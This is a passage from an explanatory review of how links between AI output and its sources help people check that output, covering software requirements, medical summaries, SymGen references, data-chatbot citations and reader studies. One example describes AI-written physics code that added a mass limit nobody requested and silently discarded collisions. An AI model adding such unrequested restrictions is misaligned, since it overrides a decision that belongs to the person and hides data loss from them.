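| Error in the code | Runs with the error, out of 10 | Visible in the tracer's report | Flagged by the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong angle between two pairs of objects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Distance to the wrong particle jet | 8 | 8 | 1 |
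| Unrequested limit on the top-quark mass | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A physicist who read the tracer's report carefully could have found the second error, which the second agent missed. This is encouraging for human checking, but nobody could have found the third error that way. The instructions asked for a plot of the top-quark mass from 100 to 250 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). In nine runs, the code also discarded all collisions outside that range, leaving 1,205, compared with 1,777 in the run without the limit.

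The tracer probably missed the limit because it works through the list of instructions, and none of them required a limit. In the same way, going through R1 to R4 would not lead to the offers box. To find additions, the tracer would also have to work from the code back to the instructions.

Hammad and Nojiri then rewrote the instructions to be more explicit, and with the larger model both top-quark errors disappeared. They resolved the error about the mass limit, however, by adding the limit to the instructions, which changed the request to match the code. That is fine if the physicist wants the limit, but whether to include it is a decision about physics that only the physicist can make.

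### Letting an agent use the links

People are slow at checking lists of missing links, so some systems give the job to an agent. *TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents that develop software together. One clarifies the requirements, one designs the program, one writes the code and one tests it. The fifth, the Validator, looks for requirements that the others have dropped.

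One requirement for eTour is that an agency must be logged in before it can edit the entry for a cultural site. ChatDev, an earlier system, generated code that left out this condition. TraceDev lists each condition and step of a requirement separately. A language model links them to parts of the design, and a parser checks whether each part of the design has a counterpart in the code. If a link is missing at either stage, the Validator reports it to the agent responsible, which revises its work up to three times.

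Chen and colleagues tested the generated code against 962 test cases for eTour. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the code covered 54.8% of the tested behaviour, as assessed by a judging model, so nearly half was absent. Without the Validator, coverage fell to 39.9%. The Validator clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't show that the links were the reason, because removing the Validator also removed the extra rounds of revision. A fairer test would give the agents the same number of revisions without telling them which links were missing.

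Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the links were correct. They argue that the links only need to be good enough to guide revisions, and that the cap on the number of rounds limits the damage from mistakes. This is reasonable for false alarms. In the 50-requirement example, an agent could investigate all 14 blanks, and the nine unnecessary investigations would only use computing time, provided that the agent didn't "repair" features that already worked. False links are more harmful. Like the compiler in ReqToCode, the parser doesn't check what the code does, so an empty login check with the right name could pass. The Validator would then not report it, and no agent would go back to fix it.

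## Medical summaries linked phrase by phrase to the patient's notes

Links between a summary and its source are better suited to exposing false statements than missing information. The source serves as the summary's specification, but a summary is supposed to leave out most of it, whereas software should meet every requirement in its specification. A source sentence that the summary doesn't cover may therefore be a dangerous omission or just good editing.

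Medical notes are a good test case because they are full of shorthand and some countries require that patients be able to read their own. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) presents a web page that shows a patient's note beside GPT-4's plain-language summary of it. Claims in the summary are shaded light blue, and pointing at one highlights the matching passage in the note. In one example, pointing at "apart from an abnormal heart sound" highlights "SEM at apex radiating to axilla", a doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur.

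### How the model makes the links

The system sends GPT-4 three prompts in a row:

1. Write a short summary of the note without jargon, concentrating on what matters to a non-expert.
2. Split the summary into claims that are as small as possible. The prompt includes examples in which the claims cover almost the whole summary.
3. Match each claim to a passage in the note.

The system recovers the links by matching the finished summary against the patient's notes. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that these links don't necessarily reflect how the model produced the summary.

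Doctors specialising in clinical informatics checked 159 links for ten notes. They judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. One of the 18 connected "sore throat and cough" to rhinopharyngitis, which often but not always causes both symptoms.

Most of the wrong links came from false statements in the summary, which no passage in the note supported. Others led to only part of the relevant text, which is probably harder for a reader to notice. In one note, a patient has already cut a diabetes drug from 20 mg a day to 10 mg, and the doctor will reduce it to 5 mg. If a summary gave the new dose as 10 mg and linked to the sentence about the earlier cut, a reader who followed the link would think the dose was correct.

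Part of the user study needed summaries and links without errors, so two doctors checked them at $60 an hour and proposed corrections. This typically took 10 to 25 minutes, or $10 to $25, for a 150-word summary of a 300-word note. A doctor could probably write the summary from scratch in less time. The cost is hard to justify for a note that only one patient will read, though the doctors worked in Word documents with comments, and better tools might speed up the checking.

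### Twenty readers and eight questions

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, mostly from a council of patients and family members. Their median age was 60. The quantitative analysis excludes one person who did not finish.

The other 20 participants each answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, then four about summaries that the doctors had verified. They had links for half of the questions in each set. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones, so random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

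| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, summary with an error | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Correct, verified summary | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Average time, summary with an error | 2.9 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Average time, all questions | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The improvement on verified summaries was not statistically significant, but the other differences were. The significance test for correctness treats all 40 answers as independent, although each person gave two. This matters little because the gap is large, at 23 answers.

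When the summary contained an error, participants got 35 of 40 questions wrong without links and 12 of 40 wrong with them. They felt about equally confident with and without links, and without them were apparently mostly unaware of their mistakes. Their confidence therefore did not indicate whether an answer needed checking.

### Why a link can help without showing where a phrase came from

In another example from the paper, the summary includes a claim that the doctor requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The model invented these tests. The note mentions new cholesterol values, but its only entry for blood pressure is "Stable, continue current". The model later matched the claim to this entry because it was the closest passage, and a reader who points at the claim can immediately see that the entry doesn't mention tests.

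By the definitions above, this link is incorrect, because the passage doesn't support the claim. It may also be unfaithful, since nobody knows what led the model to add the tests. The link still works because it takes the reader to what the note actually says about blood pressure, and it only has to get the topic right to do that. Some of the 12 links the doctors marked as wrong may have been useful in this way, so the share of correct links probably understates how well the system exposes errors.

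The mechanism fails if the note has nothing on the topic of a claim. The model should then leave the claim unlinked, and the only warning to the reader is that the claim has no blue background. The model could instead link the claim to a vaguely related passage. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that such a link may make readers overestimate the summary's accuracy.

### How much the study shows about ordinary reading

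The questions in the first half were about the facts that the summaries had got wrong, so participants knew which phrase to look up, whereas a patient at home has to pick it out of the whole summary. Doctors who reviewed 34 of GPT-4's summaries found fabrications in three and extrapolations (claims that go beyond the note) in three. If those were six different summaries, and every summary had about 16 links as in the accuracy check, a patient would have to follow roughly 90 links for each faulty summary.

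At the end of the session, participants had five to ten minutes with one of their own medical notes. Three tried every link, and two used the links in both directions, mainly to check the summary. Others used the links to navigate the note or understand its jargon. One participant found an error in the note itself.

The researchers told participants that experts had validated the verified summaries, so people could reasonably answer from the summary alone. This may explain why the links added less for these summaries. The verified summaries also always came second, when participants had more practice, so the difference between the two halves of the study doesn't measure the effect of expert checking alone.

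### When the linked passage is out of date

Notes in a patient's record can contradict each other, because doctors change their minds and patients recover. A summary may therefore repeat something that was true last year but no longer is, with a link to a passage that fully supports it.

Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals, answers questions about a patient's record and cites a passage for each claim. Gao, Balu and colleagues checked 187 of its claims by hand in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*. They judged six unsupported, none of them a pure invention. One of the two main kinds of error was relying on old information that a more recent document contradicted, which a user can't catch by reading only the cited passage.

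AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recorded consultation, can make a similar mistake within a single conversation. *One note in three* (2026) examines errors by three of these products. In one consultation, two of them recorded a treatment as delivered although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A link to the sentence that first mentions the treatment would appear to confirm the note, because the retraction is elsewhere in the conversation.

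### Facts that the summary leaves out

The heart-murmur example also contains an omission. The summary describes the examination as mostly normal apart from the heart sound, but the note records a blood pressure of 148/74, above the common threshold of 140/90 for high blood pressure, followed by a second reading of 136/74. The summary's account of the examination mentions neither reading, so a reader who follows every link from that account could still miss them.

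Traceable Text also has links from the note to the summary. Pointing at a passage in the note highlights its counterpart in the summary, and holding down a key highlights every passage in the note that has a counterpart. The passages that aren't highlighted are the ones the summary left out. But this view is off by default to avoid clutter, and the study did not test whether people could find omissions with it. They would also have to separate important omissions from details the summary was right to drop.

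AI medical summaries can omit facts more often than they invent them. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital, where an AI system drafted summaries of patients' stays and linked each statement to its source note. Doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts. They reported missing information in 25, factual mistakes in 20, made-up content in two and wrong citations in none. Some of the missing facts came from laboratory data stored outside the notes, so even perfect links to the notes could not have exposed those omissions.

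The doctors rated 88 of the 100 drafts as having no potential for harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the researchers concluded that physicians could identify the omissions on review. That conclusion is partly circular, because the count includes only omissions that a physician had identified. These physicians were also responsible for the patients. A doctor meeting a patient for the first time, or a patient reading about an unfamiliar test, is less likely to know what is missing.

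A summary can also be accurate but incomplete. In a pilot study of breast cancer patients' records, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, the summaries were generally clear, relevant and accurate, but 45% were not thorough. The exact rate of omissions is uncertain. *One note in three* found that omissions made up 23.1% of errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits of AI scribes, and attributes the gap to differences in method.

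Automatic checks can also miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines language models that review clinical notes for errors. One of its prompts tells the model to consider "each thing in the note" that differs in wording from the conversation. A model that follows this instruction will miss a symptom that the note leaves out.

*CARE* (2026) instead starts from the source and flags sentences that the summary left out but perhaps should have covered. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, edited summaries with and without these flags. Editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points either way, according to an automated assessment by GPT-5. The clinicians independently marked only about half of the flagged sentences as important. There was no sign that the flags made the edited summaries more complete, though a study with three people could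 easily have missed a modest benefit.

### What happens when clinicians use linked summaries

Links may help clinicians less than they helped the patients in Kambhamettu's study, because clinicians can already read the shorthand. Several recent studies have given clinicians linked summaries or answers, but they compared these with the bare record or usual practice, or made no comparison. Because the studies didn't compare linked summaries or answers with unlinked ones, they can't confirm or contradict the jump from 12.5% to 70%.

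The largest study, *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026), had 46 participants, including medical students. Clicking a sentence in the summary opened the original note at the matching sentence. Participants rated the interface's usability 86 out of 100 on average, but the study did not measure whether they found errors or worked faster. Two of the authors are from the company Abstractive Health.

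The system chose the source sentence that a program estimated to be closest in meaning, and labeled the match "verified" if the similarity was at least 0.70. This label is risky because "continue the drug" and "stop the drug" are similar sentences with opposite instructions. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) instead describes links measured from attention, the internal weights a model gives to different parts of its input. Its system uses these weights to cite sources while the model is still writing the summary. They can also help detect unsupported statements, but how well depends on whether the model has had extra training on medical data.

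Gao and colleagues ran a randomised trial of Scout with 20 clinical staff, who each worked through ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. Senior doctors who didn't know which method had produced each answer rated the answers about equally accurate, and those produced with Scout somewhat more complete. However, Scout also searches the record and drafts the answer, so the time saved may have little to do with its citations. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, and Gao and colleagues suggest this is because people feel surer of facts they have found themselves.

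Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, found that summaries did not significantly improve physicians' speed or accuracy. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They got 86.7% right in 9.5 minutes with a summary and 88.1% right in 10.3 minutes without one. The references were at the bottom of the summary, and some physicians asked to see them by hovering, as in Traceable Text. Physicians with a summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, apparently without opening the notes behind it.

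Links may make a single fact faster to look up without shortening a full review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports that paired each section with a chart of the patient's data. They changed only about 8% of the content, but the review took as long as usual because they were responsible for the report and had to check all of it.

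Clinicians seem to follow only a few links when they aren't required to check everything. *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* recorded 87 chart reviews in which physicians could click through from an overview to the original notes. They opened an average of 2.9 links per review, ranging from 0.9 for one patient case to 5.8 for another. Greater caution may not change this much. Outside medicine, *PAPERTRAIL* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) found that linking claims to evidence made people more wary of AI answers about scientific papers, but no less likely to rely on AI-generated edits.

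A study at New York University's hospitals shows that false statements can remain in an AI summary without links, even after a doctor edits it. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), junior doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each of two summaries, one by an AI system and one by a physician. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions without knowing which was which. They found the AI version more complete, but they judged the physician's version freer of false statements in 26% of comparisons and the AI version freer in only 9.5%. Most of these differences were slight.

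The hospital and its software supplier have since added citations to the drafts. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, expect the citations to help busy clinicians find and verify statements, but warn about the limits of human vigilance. Repeating the three-minute editing test on the same AI drafts, with and without citations, would show how many more errors doctors remove with them.

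## Figures in a text linked to the data and calculations behind them

The medical tools had to search a doctor's prose for the passage behind each claim. If the source is a table, each value is already in a labeled field, so a model can write a reference to the field instead of the value, and an ordinary program then replaces the reference with the value stored there. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen.

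### The model names the field and software inserts the value

One of the test cases is writing summaries of basketball games from their statistics. The prompt can include a worked example, which looks like this in simplified form:

```
Data:          visitor: Miami Heat, 99 points
               home:    Orlando Magic, 92 points

Model writes:  The {visitor.name} took down the {home.name}
               {visitor.points}-{home.points} on Saturday night.

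Reader sees:   The Miami Heat took down the Orlando Magic
               99-92 on Saturday night.
```

The reader's screen highlights the inserted values. Pointing at "99" shows a description of the field and highlights the matching cell in the table. The words "on Saturday night" have no reference, so the reader knows to check them another way.

The program copied 99 from that cell, so the number is linked to the cell by construction. But the model chose which cell to name, and that choice is only as reliable as any other declared link.

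This method prevents misquotation. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes errors in quoting table values as a pervasive weakness of language models. With SymGen, the model doesn't write the digits of a linked value, so it can't get them wrong. If it names a field that doesn't exist, the program prints "undefined", which a reader will notice.

Weaker models sometimes wrote references that the program couldn't process. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose but only 21 with references. GPT-4 gave 30 in ordinary prose and 28 with references. Most of the badly formed references involved one awkwardly named field, "50DayMovingAverage".

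### A real value from the wrong field

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues trained participants in their user study with an example in which a summary gives Stephen Curry 38 points but the table gives him 37. Pointing at the 38 shows that the program copied the value correctly but from the wrong field, his team's three-point shooting percentage.

Comparing a number with the source table can reveal an error in an ordinary summary, but not in SymGen's output, where the number always matches the linked cell. The reader instead has to check whether the cell's label fits the sentence. *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from the researchers' own department, MIT EECS, acknowledges that the model could cite an incorrect variable and the person checking might not notice.

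Such errors were rare. Three of the researchers checked the references in summaries of 20 games and judged 99.77% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. But a summary contains many references. If each summary had 40, each with GPT-4's error rate of 0.48%, about one summary in six would contain at least one error.

A simple program that added the links afterwards by searching for matching numbers did far worse. It was right only 35.4% of the time on GPT-3.5's summaries and 46.1% on GPT-4's. A game's data has about 644 fields on average, and many hold small numbers, so a "7" in the text could have come from any of several players.

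Software can also check a number instead of inserting it. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes that the model write each number with the identifier of a record, such as the World Bank's figure for economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. Before displaying the number, the software compares it with the record and adds a badge if the two match. This makes rounding easier than inserting the stored value, because a rule can accept 5.7 as a match for the stored growth figure of 5.69201612823412.

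Like a value inserted by SymGen, a number with a badge can match its source and still be the wrong number for the sentence. If a sentence about the Philippines cited another country's record and quoted it accurately, the number would still get a badge. Solatorio warns that users may take badges as guarantees that the whole statement is right. The system can't yet verify numbers calculated from several records, such as ratios. Numbers that the model doesn't tag get no badge, even if they are correct.

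*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that compares the dates, serial numbers and values in a finished report with the report's input, without using identifiers. It caught over 83% of those that the input didn't support.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to check game summaries against a table of statistics. Each person checked four summaries, two with links and two without, and earned a reward for each correct answer. Every summary had a 50% chance of containing an error. The researchers made each error by replacing a reference to one field with a reference to another whose value differed by no more than two, so every error was a real value from the wrong field.

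| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per summary, in minutes | 2.50 | 1.98 |
| Confidence in the answer, out of 5 | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding, out of 5 | 3.63 | 4.14 |

People were about 20% faster with links, but no better at telling whether a summary contained an error. This is surprising, because pointing at the wrong number would have displayed the name of the wrong field. Some participants may have checked only that the highlighted cell contained the same number, which it always did. The study had only 120 judgements with links and 120 without, so it could also have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

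Links probably made more difference in Traceable Text, where they greatly helped people with faulty summaries, because the source was harder to use. Patients struggled to find and understand the relevant line of a doctor's shorthand, whereas a player's points are easy to look up in a labelled table. One participant in the SymGen study said that comparing the data was possible without links and "just took longer". If so, links to a readable table mainly save time, which is still useful because people at work may give up on a check that takes too long.

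### Linking words as well as numbers

SymGen links the numbers in a text to the data, but the model still writes the words between them. The paper reproduces a GPT-4 summary, written without these references, of a game between the Atlanta Hawks and the Orlando Magic. It says the Hawks "maintained their lead throughout the game", but the quarter scores in the data show that the Magic led 45 to 42 at half-time. References would have linked every number in the summary to the data, but they would not have corrected this claim.

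*AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (Piscitelli, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) extends links to phrases such as "better than" and "the lowest". An author selects a phrase, and a model writes a short expression that computes it from the data. When a reader points at the phrase "does not further improve", the page highlights the results being compared. If those results had shown a further improvement, the same expression would have produced "further improves".

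GPT-4o wrote a correct expression in 74.9% of cases when it was given the phrase the expression had to produce, and in 57.1% when it wasn't. It succeeded with 97% of phrases about the highest or lowest value, but with only 20% of those that required a difference between two values and none of those that ranked items.

An expression can also produce the right words by accident. In one test, the model was supposed to look up the running time of a system called LSTM, but its expression looked up LSTM2 instead. The output was still correct, so checking the value didn't reveal the mistake. The researchers found it by changing the data and running the expression again. Such a test could catch many of SymGen's wrong fields too, because changing Curry's points would not change the 38 in the text. Piscitelli and colleagues have so far used these tests only to evaluate their tool, and authors who use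 it must inspect the links themselves.

A calculated figure is harder to link to its data because no single cell contains it. SymGen's references can include arithmetic, so the model can get a half-time score by adding the scores from the first two quarters. In one faulty output, the model added one to a value for no good reason, and anyone who looked at the expression could see the "+1". *TraceBack* (2026) describes a system that recovers links to individual cells after generation, including the cells used in intermediate steps. *Literate Execution* (2026) attaches explanations to the intermediate values, but has no formal user study yet.

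### What 31.3% is a percentage of

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for data about website visits. The data record the pages that people open during each visit, in order, along with details such as the visitor's country and device. The paper starts with a simplified version of a real session with Google's Gemini. A product manager asks whether international shoppers on mobile phones run into difficulties. Gemini points to South Africa, where the "main drop-off" comes between adding an item to the cart and starting to check out, with 31.30% of users leaving at that stage.

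The manager can't tell whether 31.30% is a share of all South African mobile users or only of those who had put something in their cart. Gemini provides its Python code, but the answer is spread over two pieces of it, and the manager doesn't program.

In the system that Law and colleagues built, an AI agent analyses data by calling ready-made functions instead of writing code. These functions add rows and columns to a *reference table*, where each row is a group of visits and each column is a calculation. For this question, the agent adds a row for mobile visits, narrows it to South Africa, and adds a column that counts the visits reaching each of four stages: viewing a page, adding an item to the cart, checking out and buying. The resulting cell stores these steps and their results, and each result has its own identifier.

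When the agent writes its answer, it attaches the relevant identifiers to each claim. If a figure comes from several results, the citation includes the arithmetic:

```
Text:      31.30%
Citation:  cell-0-0-6  −  cell-0-0-7
Values:    67.3%       −  36%         =  31.3%
           (added an      (reached
           item to cart)  checkout)
```

Pointing at "31.30%" opens a panel with the two filters, the four stages and the subtraction. SQLucid also displays intermediate results, but it attaches them to the steps of a query rather than to a figure in a sentence.

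The manager can see from the panel that 67.3% and 36% are both shares of all South African mobile visits, so the 31.3% difference between them is too. As a share of visits in which somebody added an item to the cart, the loss is 31.3 divided by 67.3, or about 47%. A manager who took 31.3% to be the share of carts abandoned would considerably underestimate the problem.

The phrase "main drop-off", which has no citation in the example, is also questionable. If every visit includes at least one page view, 32.7% of visits end before anything goes into the cart, slightly more than the 31.3% lost at the next stage. The later loss is larger only as a share of the visits that reached that stage, at 47% against 32.7%. The sentence therefore seems to use one measure for its number and another for the word "main". The citation format also allows citations for comparisons and claims in words, so it could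 have covered this phrase, but only if the model had added the citation.

The panel shows the steps reliably because software records them as it carries them out. But the model chooses which results to cite, so it could pick the wrong ones, as with SymGen. It also writes "31.30%" itself, so it can misquote a result, though the number in the text would then differ from the one in the panel. Law and colleagues evaluated how people judge the cited claims, but not how often the agent cites the right results.

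### Two experiments with 90 people each

Both experiments used ten statements about an online shop's visitors. Participants worked in jobs related to data analysis and had used chatbots. The researchers divided them into three groups of 30. The first group saw each statement with a panel showing the steps behind it, the second saw each statement with commented Python code and the code's output, and the third saw only the statements. Participants rated how accurate each statement seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), and then rated the chatbot's overall reliability and how well they understood its steps.

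In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. In the second, with 90 new participants, four contained errors.

| Average rating, from −3 to +3 | Citations | Code | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Accuracy of the statements, all correct | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Understanding of the steps | 2.40 | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Accuracy of the six correct statements | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
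| Accuracy of the four incorrect statements | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Overall reliability | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

For correct statements, citations and code both raised the ratings well above those of the group with neither, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two. People felt they understood the steps better with citations in the first experiment, but not in the second.

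The first experiment can't show that citations improve judgement. Every statement was true, so anything that made participants more trusting would also have made their ratings more accurate. The code group's results give some reason for concern, because 17 of its 30 members were beginners at programming or had no experience, yet the group rated the statements almost as highly as people who saw the steps in plain form. They may have compared the statements with the numbers in the code's output, which is a reasonable check but wouldn't reveal a mistake in the calculation.

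The second experiment is more informative because it included incorrect statements. The code group's average for these statements was close to zero, so code helped somewhat. But this group still rated the chatbot's reliability at 1.80, although four of its ten statements were wrong. One member explained that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs".

### A link and a warning at once

The largest difference in the table, between −2.17 with citations and 0.03 with code, may not be due to the links alone. In the second experiment, the researchers also marked every error in red for the citation group, both in the statement and in the panel, but gave the code group no such warning. A participant could have given a red statement the lowest rating without reading any of the steps behind it.

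The experiment tested links and colours together because it was meant to imitate a second version of Law and colleagues' system, which checks existing claims and marks correct ones in blue and incorrect ones in red. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to use that version, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the link from that of the red warning. That would take two more groups, one with the panel but no red marks and one with red marks but no panel.

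The errors suggest that much of the effect came from the warning. In two of the four statements, the chatbot supposedly misreported a correct result. For example, the United States had 1,844 times as many visits as Colombia, not over 2,000 times as stated. A reader could find this error by comparing the statement with an unmarked panel.

The other two errors were missing filters. According to one statement, email brings in about 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation behind it covered all ages. Without the red mark, a reader would have to notice that the panel lacks a step for age. SQLucid's users and automatic checks of database queries also had trouble with missing conditions.

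The missing filters also make the groups harder to compare. Law and colleagues describe creating these errors by removing a filter from the panel or the code, without changing the statements, which had been correct in the first experiment. If so, the group with neither citations nor code saw two statements that were true of the data, yet their ratings counted as ratings of incorrect statements. This makes the 1.63 hard to interpret, because a high rating was partly deserved. The other two groups weren't affected in the same way, since they could see that the calculation didn't support the claim.

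The red marks were also always right, and the experiment included no errors that the system had wrongly approved. A real checking system would miss some errors and display them in blue, along with steps that appear to support them. Such errors might be very convincing, since participants gave correct statements with citations an average of 2.79, close to the maximum.

Participants also didn't have to open the links, because the panel was already on the screen beside each statement. In the SymGen study, people had to point at a number to see its source, and a citation to a web page similarly helps only those who follow it.

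Law and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether people made better decisions, and that someone who recognises a wrong claim may not know how to correct it. The manager could correct the email statement by repeating the calculation for people aged 45 to 70, or by keeping the 45% and changing the sentence to cover all ages. Either change would make the statement match its calculation, but only the first would answer a question about older customers.

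## Source passages, explanations and citations offered for checking answers

A number in a report can link to a single table cell, but an answer taken from an article or the web is based on prose. To help readers check such an answer, a tool can show them the whole document, a few passages from it, or an explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), from the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared how well people catch wrong answers when given each of these.

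### Passages compared with explanations

A language model extracted five facts from each of three news articles about threatened animals, including where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers also had the model write plausible wrong answers, such as Alberta instead of Scotland. About 30% of the answers each participant saw were wrong.

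The 162 participants, all recruited online, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. A button beside the answer opened one kind of support, which differed between three groups of 54. The first group got the full article as a PDF, which the other two groups could not open. The second got the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer and its heading, according to a standard search formula. The third got an explanation written by a language model.

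| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement, in seconds | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the two above them, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

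The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. If 30 out of 100 answers were wrong, people shown explanations would accept about 18 of the wrong ones, compared with 8 for people shown the full article and 6 for people shown passages. The passage group would reject about 11 right answers, and the explanation group only one. Wrongly accepted answers are a problem for someone building a dataset because they stay in the data, while wrongly rejected ones usually just need a second look.

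Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading as models improve. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, the explanation group would have the highest accuracy, at about 92%. But they would still miss six in ten errors, and would barely beat the 90% they would get by accepting every answer unread.

According to Irons and colleagues, the difference arises because retrieving passages automates the search but leaves the decision to the reader, whereas the explanation also recommends a decision. Passages can expose a wrong answer, as a link exposed the invented blood-pressure tests in the medical summary. If an answer wrongly says that researchers used "thermal-imaging cameras" on drones, a search for that claim will probably find the paragraph about the motion-activated cameras they actually used.

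People given explanations had little sense that they were missing more errors than the other groups. Average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanation group also rated the AI that produced the answers as more trustworthy, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group and 4.3 in the passage group.

However, the experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers prompted the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so they had good reason to mistake a one-sided argument for the result of a check. The model sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations, which may account for some of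 the errors this group caught. Explanations from a model that actually checked the answers might have done less harm. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer, which reduced but did not eliminate over-reliance in earlier work.

For short answers, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but not significantly so. Three passages may not cover a list of threats, which can draw on paragraphs from all over an article. The passage group accepted fewer of these complex answers than the full-article group did, perhaps because people rejected what they could not confirm. This part of the analysis was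 exploratory, so it needs repeating.

The results also come only from people who looked at the support. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which a participant had hardly opened the support, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, left people free to ignore the sources. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to three web pages, both or neither. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so that participants would have a reason to consult Theta.

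| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. With sources alone, people accepted six percentage points more of the right answers and ten points fewer of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that reduction in wrong answers accepted. Even with sources alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were relevant and generally accurate.

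*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, suggests that sources make answers easier to check, while an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. One result from Kim's experiment fits this. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask it a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 28% did if it gave one.

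An explanation can also reveal an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that over two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, along with population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

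That comparison is less reliable than the others because the contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. Users also can't count on contradictions to help them spot wrong answers, since better models will probably contradict themselves less often, and some of their wrong answers will then come with consistent explanations.

Participants opened at least one source for about 26% of the answers that had sources. They rejected wrong answers 37% of the time when they had opened a source and 24% of the time when they had not. The gap may partly reflect differences between people who open links and people who don't, or doubts participants already had about the answer. Participants who opened a source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, so getting people to open sources would solve only part of the problem. Participants also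 had to find the relevant sentence on a web page, whereas those in the CSIRO experiment saw passages that had already been selected.

Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT. One participant asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources and found the mistake.

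### How often people open the links

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in answers from nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The students read answers to set questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judged whether they were accurate, without anyone mentioning the references to them.

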